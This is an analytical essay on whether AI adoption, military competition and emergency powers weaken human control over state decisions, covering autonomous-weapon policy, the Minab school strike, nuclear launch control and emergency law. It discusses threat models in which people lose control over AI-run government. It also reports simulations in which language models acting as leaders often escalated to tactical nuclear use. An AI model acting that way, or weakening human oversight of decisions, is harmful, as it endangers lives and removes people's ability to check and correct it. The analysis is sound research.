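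AI could make governments less dependent on people. If AI does most of the work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits instead of wages. If AI runs surveillance and weapons, the government needs fewer police and soldiers, who might refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. If AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may be unable to use it without an AI of their own.

A government would have reasons to replace officials with AI. AI administrators cost less and, if the government can control them, do not take bribes or build rival centres of power. Other states would be doing the same. Elections could continue, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring what voters wanted.

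The change in tax revenue could be large. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national income:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital owners' share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60% of income, roughly the long-run American figure that Kulveit and colleagues give, the maximum is 37.5% of national income. If workers receive 10%, the maximum falls to about 9%.

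Kulveit and colleagues give rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue, as a real example of such a state. Because citizens pay little tax, they take less part in politics, and the government can spend the oil money on keeping elites and the armed forces loyal. Irwin and colleagues repeat the comparison but overstate it, claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This claim also obscures the mechanism, since handing out money is one way for such governments to avoid sharing power.

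The comparison is better evidence about accountability than about rule by machines. Identifiable people firmly govern the oil monarchies, and a state that no longer needed its citizens could likewise keep a human veto in the hands of a ruler nobody could remove. The danger to the veto is indirect, because citizens without leverage cannot punish a government that drops it. But a state that stops needing its citizens' money does not automatically lose accountability. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from.

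Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. It would replace lost revenue, but it would also make the state dependent on AI for revenue, which worries Kulveit and colleagues. The tax would fall only on services sold to final consumers, which reduces this concern a little because the state would still need people with money to spend.

Jedlička makes the most detailed objection to the theory. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to absorb job losses than the United States. This is a fair criticism of the claim that disempowerment would be global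 and permanent, but a weaker reply to the mechanism, since Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies more simply that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep voting, so the disagreement is over whether governments would still have to respond to voters. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they cannot threaten an algorithm into obedience and will have more redundant, disaffected citizens. That might restrain a dictator, unless automated policing worked well enough to contain the unrest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that delegation is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still replace the systems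 and revise the arrangement.

Kulveit and colleagues' theory is most convincing about what would happen if AI replaced most human work. Under it, a government would have little reason to drop the human veto before AI had done so.

### Speed is worth little without reliability

A state that cannot trust its AI also gains less by acting quickly. Suppose dropping the veto brings the expected advantage only 80% of the time. In the two-state game, the gain from being ahead falls from 4 to 3.2. The loss from falling behind falls from 6 to 4.8, because the rival's system is no more reliable. Both are now smaller than the drawbacks of dropping the veto, which total 5, so the trust dilemma disappears and each state should keep its veto whatever the other does.

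AI advice will probably be somewhat unreliable when states are rivals. Rendall and colleagues warn that adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced AI systems, and that AI short of superintelligence may overlook things that people grasp intuitively. If no official can veto the AI's decisions, an enemy has to deceive only the AI.

Better AI would weaken this protection. As accidents become rarer and fast decisions more dependable, states move up the table from having no reason to drop the veto, to the trust dilemma, and then to the prisoner's dilemma. If accidents stopped altogether, keeping the veto would be a state's best choice whatever its rival did only if the loss of legitimacy from dropping it were greater than 6.

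### The Manchester Compact

An agreement could help by making it less advantageous to drop the human veto, or by making each state more confident that the other will keep its veto. In a prisoner's dilemma, only the first helps, because a state does better by dropping its veto even when it is sure that its rival will keep one.

The most prominent current proposal is the Manchester Compact. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham, the UK Prime Minister, wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign it at a summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails: people's ability to step in when AI goes wrong, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good purposes such as science and medicine. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript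 published by the MP Liam Byrne, Burnham suggests that independent experts might work inside AI companies. He also quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests AI systems. In it, the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it said it was highly uncertain.

Most of these guardrails concern the companies that build AI, and none requires ministers to make their own decisions. In the two-state game, the Compact could make the veto harder to keep. If inspections and incident reports make AI safer, they reduce the expected harm from accidents when a state drops the veto, which pushes states towards the prisoner's dilemma. The public promise of human control would offset this only if it increased the loss of legitimacy from dropping the veto by at least as much.

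The Compact also needs American support, because without it American companies and agencies would not be covered. ABC News reports that President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A president with that view could still make every decision personally, but other governments would have no commitment to rely on.

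### Why outsiders can hardly check who decided

Even a treaty that did require human decisions would be hard to verify, because other governments cannot easily tell whether a minister considered an order for an hour or signed it unread. A response to a complicated event within two seconds can reveal that no human had time to veto it. But a slow response does not show that a human reviewed the decision, because software can be programmed to delay.

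Inspectors could run the same tests as a domestic auditor, such as planting errors, but they would need access to the government's deliberations, possibly during a crisis. *The Manhattan Trap* discusses this problem in arms control, drawing on research by Coe and Vaynman. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without endangering its security. It works best when a forbidden technology looks different from permitted ones and is not integrated into the rest of the state. A human veto meets neither condition, because the same AI system can run with or without one and may be connected to most of a ministry's work. An official could also switch off the approval step after the inspectors leave.

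This makes the veto harder to cover by treaty than superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* expects satellites and other national surveillance to detect the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need. It also argues that verification can be imperfect when mutual restraint is far better than mutual racing, because states then need less confidence in each other. For most decisions, the benefit of mutual restraint over racing is probably smaller with the veto, so states would need more confidence in each other. They would also have less evidence that others were complying.

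Access is already a problem with companies. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. A defence ministry would have stronger reasons than a company to refuse access.

### Law as a commitment

Domestic law can do some of what inspectors cannot. Suppose courts cancel any order not made by an official, and this adds 3 to the cost of dropping the veto. If both states in the prisoner's dilemma pass such a law, the total cost of dropping the veto rises from 2 to 5 for each state. They are then in a trust dilemma, where both can keep the veto.

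If only one state passes the law, its rival still drops its veto. The state with the law then gets 4 by obeying it and 5 by breaking it, so its government has a reason to suspend it. Raising the penalty from 3 to 5 would reduce the payoff for breaking the law to 3, so the state would keep its veto, but it would stay behind its rival. Under competition, a law therefore needs either a penalty that outweighs the loss from falling behind or similar laws in rival states. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when they believe their survival is at stake.

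Foreign governments also have to believe that the law is enforced. If a country has independent courts that publish their judgments, other governments can check whether judges cancel orders that no official made. A state whose courts obey the executive could pass the same law without convincing anyone. Even where courts are independent, judges see many more disputes about benefits, tax and immigration than about secret security decisions, where competition between states is strongest.

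## Has military competition already weakened human control over force?

War should be the hardest test of human control, because an enemy can exploit a slow decision within seconds and an officer who hesitates may be killed. A government that keeps people in charge of force under those conditions could probably keep them in charge of routine civilian decisions, such as parking appeals. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, which publishes its rule on autonomous weapons and used AI heavily in its 2026 war on Iran.

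### The American rule on human judgment

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the current version, from January 2023, classifies weapons by what the operator does. A person selects the target for a semi-autonomous weapon, which may then steer itself there. A human-supervised weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

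The directive permits all three. It requires only that weapons be designed to allow the people in charge of them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning depends on the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation. Exercising judgment does not have to mean approving each shot. A commander can satisfy the rule by deciding that it would be lawful to use an autonomous drone over a stretch of sea and then releasing it, without seeing any of the targets. If the human-authorship norm requires a person who can stop each attack before it happens, American policy has not guaranteed that since at least 2012.

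The directive is stricter about reliability. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask for more instructions. If machine learning changes how it operates, the Pentagon must test it again. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before development, and three must approve it again before the forces can use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that as of March 2019 the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the senior review. Either the armed services were not building such weapons, or the exemptions covered the ones they built.

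Congress now requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, to notify Congress of waivers, and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These laws make changes to the directive easier to see but do not forbid them.

### A rewrite and a new command

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum makes the argument from competition. It claims that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy while competitors fielded autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

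The same memorandum requires an unbroken chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals, and keeps commanders accountable. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. This is weaker than requiring prior approval, because a person can correct a system after it has started to act.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. American forces may follow this practice, but the directive does not require it.

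People disagree about the rewrite partly because they disagree about whether the armed forces can be relied on to want safe weapons. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to more attacks on friendly troops and civilians. An enemy could even provoke such an incident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update, told NOTUS that he was less worried because the military will want its weapons to be reliable, but he thought Congress should put the human role into law.

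*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. Systems would need a way for people to intervene, a manual fallback, and records of how they selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and over the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" would be as flexible in a statute as it is in the directive, but the records would help an investigator determine whether anyone had exercised judgment.

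Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with initial operations due by 1 October 2027. It is meant to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. As Vincent describes it, the memo does not change who must approve an attack. Congress must authorise a unified command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass.

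The command is more likely to affect human control through money and numbers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Pentagon's existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million. The budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, some 240 times as much. Meanwhile, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate bill would rely on that office to check that autonomous weapons work.

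Large numbers of drones also put practical pressure on the human role. CSIS estimates that one small attack drone in Ukraine needs a team of three to six people and a continuous radio link. An army with a hundred thousand drones cannot find that many crews, and an enemy can jam the link. A jammed drone cannot receive human approval for a strike, so however fast or well trained the officers are, its designers have to choose between a weapon that fails and one that selects its own target.

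### Anthropic's limits and Amodei's condition

The sharpest public dispute over autonomous weapons in 2026 was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Liang reports that on 9 January Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, one of several measures that Liang calls unprecedented coercion of a major American technology company.

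But Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons on principle. In a CBS interview that February, its head, Dario Amodei, argued that they might be needed if adversaries fielded them first. His objection was to using present AI systems without a person, because they are not reliable enough. Senior US defence officials have also said the country may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the technology was ready and who should decide that, but both saw a rival's autonomous weapons as a possible reason for the US to have them too.

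This is how a player in a trust dilemma behaves, and it works only if each side can see what the other has fielded. That is hard to establish. The CSIS paper states that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. If researchers who study that war cannot settle whether Amodei's condition has been met, a defence ministry under pressure can easily decide that it has.

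The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a government but not the head of Anthropic, and an army cannot easily fight with software whose supplier may object halfway through a campaign. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter, without the government's approval, an AI system that forces depend on. It also directs them to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. The weakness is the phrase "any lawful use", since American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A supplier's refusal was one of the few limits that did not depend on the Pentagon's judgment, and the government has now given suppliers a financial reason not to refuse.

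### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits. American forces used Maven, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran within Maven. NOTUS cites a reported 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

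That day two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration that relays a Bloomberg investigation.

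That newsletter's headline goes further than the evidence. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg several causes: old intelligence, out-of-date satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because software can work as its makers intended and still recommend a school that its records list as a military building.

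Nobody has shown that a machine launched the missiles by itself. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, though this was an informed guess. Investigators began interviewing service members in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. The public therefore does not know who approved the strike, how long that person had to decide, or what information was on the screen.

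Critics at a hearing in Washington argued that AI may propose targets faster than people can verify them, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The first day's pace of one attack every 86 seconds only partly supports this worry. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of thought, because many officers can work at once and planners can prepare a list before a war begins. Checking each of 1,000 targets for an hour would take 125 people one eight-hour shift, which is well within the means of the American military.

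A school building also cannot move, and the United States and its ally chose the day the war began. Some targets, such as a missile launcher on a truck, disappear if an officer hesitates. At Minab, another day of checking would probably have done little harm, while the mistake killed more than 150 people. A reviewer who could only cancel attacks would have been worth having even if most cancellations had been unnecessary. So Minab is poor evidence that an enemy's speed forced the United States to give up careful review. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the military had cut the staff who do such work and relied on software to replace them.

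Human approval is also weak protection if the human has only the same information as the machine. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, with no AI involved. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so Ramos, who led an American platoon, authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two of their own soldiers. Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, although autonomous weapons might work over open sea or at high altitude. The incident supports this conclusion less well than Ramos suggests, since human judgment failed when all the information was wrong in the same way. But Ramos told the commander at once whose decision it had been, whereas after months of investigation into Minab, the public still has not been told who was responsible.

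Directive 3000.09 does little about this problem because it mostly covers the weapon itself. A Tomahawk that flies to a building chosen by a person is at most semi-autonomous, no matter how that person chose it. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should count targeting software as a weapon if it can select and attack targets without an operator. This would close one gap, but it wouldn't cover software that recommends a target and waits for an officer to click, which is how Maven reportedly worked at Minab.

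The Pentagon expanded its commitment to AI after the strike. CSIS reports that in March, within weeks of Minab, the deputy secretary of defense made Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that the command responsible for the war has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. If the new checks use recent images, they may well prevent another Minab. But one machine would propose the target and another would confirm it before an officer saw either result.

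### What governments agreed in Geneva

An international rule on autonomous weapons could reassure governments that fear a rival will deploy them first. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The forum works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

On 21 November 2026, governments at the U.N. agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. About 30 countries want an outright ban, the Congressional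 Research Service reports, but the US government does not support one, arguing that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians.

China has a third position. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as having all five of these features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so China could support this ban and still build almost any autonomous weapon it found useful.

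The decision is more than the talks had produced in over a decade, and even a nonbinding text could embarrass a government that ignored it. But the states with the largest arsenals have so far avoided any promise that would require them to give up much. The text is due only in late 2028, more than a year after the American command is scheduled to start work.

### Why nuclear launch looks different

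Governments are much firmer about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The following month a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a President's nuclear orders. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

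In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the President. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published documents on this in 1998. Eisenhower gave up part of the final say under military pressure, but he gave it to other people, not to machines.

The Soviet Union came closer to automating nuclear retaliation. Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a system that went on duty in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In the version they built, the leadership had to activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and a small group of officers in a deep bunker lost contact with the high command, the officers could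 launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire. Perimeter may even have made it easier to wait, because a leader who doubted a warning of attack no longer had to launch before the missiles landed.

Hoffman also describes an alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The warning system did not have that knowledge, and an officer at Minab would also have needed to know something that the system did not.

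Several things make the human role easier to keep with nuclear weapons. Submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate later, so a leader can take another hour to decide without losing the ability to retaliate. Launch decisions are rare, so AI's ability to handle many decisions is no advantage. An accident could destroy the country that caused it, and in the two-state game neither side has a reason to drop its veto when the potential loss is that large. Rulers also have a selfish reason to guard the power to launch. And nobody can show that an AI makes better nuclear decisions, because there is no record of nuclear wars to test it against.

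The nuclear norm is therefore firm partly because the pressure on it is weaker. It offers some reason to expect human control over other decisions with rare, irreversible results, but little reason to expect it over air strikes. The norm also covers only the decision to launch. Liang notes that the Senate draft does not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A President with ten minutes to decide depends almost entirely on what the warning system and the list of options show, and a government could let AI shape both without breaking a promise about the launch itself.

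### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to find out how AI would behave if leaders asked it for advice in such a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

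In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or fully gave way, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A government that tests an AI adviser in calm conditions may therefore not see how it would behave in a crisis.

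An earlier experiment with a different design had similar results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. All five models they tested tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict.

The 95% figure comes from 21 games among three models, all since replaced by stronger ones, and nuclear weapons were an option on every turn. No people played the same game, so the figure does not show that the models were more warlike than humans would be. Players in a game, whether human or machine, also do not expect anyone to die.

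In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and compared their choices with those of language models playing the same roles. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly on particular actions. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, which suggests that the models are poor stand-ins for individual leaders.

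Even that comparison leaves out most of what influences a head of government in a crisis, such as fear for a real city, a call from an ally or a general's threat to resign. It also had people and models decide separately, whereas a real leader would probably hear the model's recommendation before choosing. To learn how AI advice affects human control, researchers would need to give experienced officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser. They would also need to plant some bad recommendations and count how many the officials reject when they have ten minutes and when they have a day.

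## Do emergencies shift decisions to machines, and do the decisions come back?

Floods, epidemics, market crashes and cyberattacks, like wars, force governments to decide quickly, and most states have emergency laws for such events. Those laws could protect the human-authorship norm because they specify who is in charge. They could also weaken it by giving a leader more decisions to make with fewer people checking them, which increases the leader's reason to sign whatever an AI system drafts.

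### What a declaration of emergency changes

About nine in ten constitutions have rules for a state of emergency, and governments use them often. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counts at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, 99 countries were under a state of emergency at the same time.

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* compares 351 past and present constitutions. By 2017, 81% of those with emergency rules let the head of state declare the emergency, up from 59% in 1950. Only 56% required anyone else to approve, usually parliament but sometimes just the cabinet. During the emergency, 69% let the government suspend some rights, and many let the head of state issue decrees. Only 15% explicitly prevented the government from dissolving the legislature, the body most likely to object.

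Ending an emergency is harder than starting one. In the Roman Republic, emergency powers expired after six months. Only 36% of constitutions surveyed in 2017 both set a time limit and required the legislature's consent to extend it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger majority for each successive extension, so that a smaller and smaller minority in parliament could end the emergency. *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions devote far more attention to how emergencies begin than to how they end.

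The United States handles emergencies mostly through statutes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, which takes little more than a signed notice. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and later presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

### One person in charge, fewer people checking

Emergency law therefore tends to give power to a known person. Bjørnskov and Voigt give the example of Rafael Trujillo, who used a hurricane in 1930 as a pretext to impose martial law on the Dominican Republic, and then ruled it for decades. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan of Turkey used a state of emergency to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and to change the constitution in the presidency's favour. A leader who has just gained such formal authority is unlikely to give it to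 a machine.

A decree power lets a president make decisions that ministries, committees and courts would normally share, but gives the president no extra time to consider them. Like the minister in the flood, the president will therefore check less. If an AI system drafts the decrees, the president may have effective authority over only a small part of the response, despite having legal authority over all of it.

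The loss of other reviewers makes this worse. Suppose an AI-drafted order contains a serious error, and a civil servant, a parliamentary committee and a court each have an independent 30% chance of catching it. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If the emergency removes the committee and delays the court until after the order has been carried out, only the civil servant is left to catch the error in time, and the chance of missing it rises to 70%. These figures are invented and probably exaggerate the difference, since real reviewers often rely on the same documents and so miss the same errors.

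Evidence from natural disasters does not support the usual argument for loosening checks on the executive in an emergency, which is that it saves lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that, for disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They also found more harm to basic human rights where an emergency was easier to declare. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since countries with badly run relief services may also be the ones that write such constitutions. Even so, the result does not suggest that removing checks helps a government handle a disaster, with or without AI.

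### The ratchet argument

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that crises explain much of the growth of American government. He described a ratchet effect, in which the government takes on new powers in a crisis and gives up some of them afterwards, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis.

Higgs gives several reasons for it. Governments in a crisis tend to use commands, such as conscription and price controls, which hide the cost that taxes would make obvious. New agencies acquire staff and clients who want them to continue. Courts approve measures that later governments can cite as precedents. Above all, people stop thinking of the new powers as exceptional.

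Powers can also return after they lapse. The federal government took over the railways in 1917 and gave them back in 1920, but during the Depression officials modelled new agencies on those of the First World War. Higgs does not treat the ratchet as automatic, though. During the depression of the 1890s, President Cleveland's government mostly refused demands to expand its powers, which Higgs attributes to beliefs at the time about what government was for.

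The argument is hard to test because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the crisis. Researchers have instead tested whether rights and institutions recover. In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) measured how quickly countries returned to their earlier levels of civil liberties and institutional quality across 850 emergencies. Recovery took longer where declaring an emergency substantially increased the executive's power. This fits Higgs's argument that officials hold on to what they gain, but slow recovery does not establish a ratchet, which requires some of the change to be permanent.

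Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. A later version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75%. Both figures are relative, so if a democracy normally had a 4% chance of declining in a given year, its chance under an emergency would be about 6.4% by the first estimate and 7% by the second. Most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The earlier version's full title describes emergencies as both a symptom and an accelerator of democratic decline. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy have a motive to declare an emergency, so some of the association would exist even if emergency powers did no damage.

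Only some of the emergency powers that governments took during the pandemic ended with it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes how the Hungarian parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely from 30 March 2020. Hungary ended that emergency in June but declared another in the autumn. When that one was about to lapse in May 2022, the government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine. V-Dem also listed 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic, but that was an early forecast and does not show how many declined.

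Some crisis powers outlast the crisis because legislatures write them into ordinary law. France kept the state of emergency it declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 for almost two years. It ended when parliament passed a counter-terrorism law that let the government use versions of several emergency powers, including restrictions on suspects' movements, without declaring an emergency. A study that counted only active states of emergency would record this as a return to normal.

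All this evidence concerns people's power over other people. The ratchet effect could work differently for decisions that pass to machines. A country might restore every suspended right on time while its ministries kept using the AI system they had bought for the crisis. Higgs's reasons would apply to such a system as well as to an agency, since the supplier would want its contract renewed and officials would be used to the system's drafts. A ruler might also keep emergency powers for a decade without handing any decisions to AI.

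### When a crisis lasts seconds

Some crises move too fast for anyone to approve each response. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). AI may make attacks even faster. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the most advanced AI models could sharply change cyber threats within months, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

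Financial markets have the longest public record of automated crisis response. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two federal market regulators, an automatic safeguard at a Chicago exchange then paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. No person could have acted that quickly. Buyers came back and prices began to recover. After the close that day, exchange officials reversed much of the damage by agreeing to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

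American stock exchanges also stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, which happened on four days in March 2020. No official has to approve the halt when it happens, but regulators agreed the threshold in public years in advance, and the halt gives people time to think. China tried a similar rule in January 2016, with thresholds of 5% and 7%. The rule closed the market twice in four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the next halt. The regulator then suspended the rule, which was easy because the regulator had written it, everyone could see its effects, and trading without it was still possible.

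Computer security leaves less room for correction. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Updates of this kind installed themselves at once so that customers' machines could recognise new attacks, and customers could not hold them back for testing. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Afterwards the company returned the decision to customers by letting them choose when to accept such updates, though delaying an update means their machines take longer to recognise new attacks.

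These systems followed fairly simple instructions, mostly to stop or block something, and did not give advice as an AI adviser would. Automatic retaliation would be much more dangerous. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, told *Wired* magazine that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would detect foreign cyberattacks and could strike back with no person involved. Snowden objected that attackers often work through other people's computers, so the program might hit a hospital in a country that had done nothing. The agency did not confirm his account.

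Speed is therefore a good argument for letting a machine block traffic or pause a market, where a mistake causes a few minutes of disruption and people can undo it. It is a weaker argument for letting the machine choose a counterattack, because once the machine has blocked the attack, officials usually have hours or days to decide whom to blame.

### When a crisis lasts weeks

Governments automated some decisions during the pandemic too, even when there was time for people to make them. In March 2020 the Israeli government used emergency regulations to let the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, track the phones of people who might have been exposed to the virus. People whose phones had been near a patient's received a text message ordering them into isolation. Some of these orders were mistakes, because location data could place two people together when there was a wall between them.

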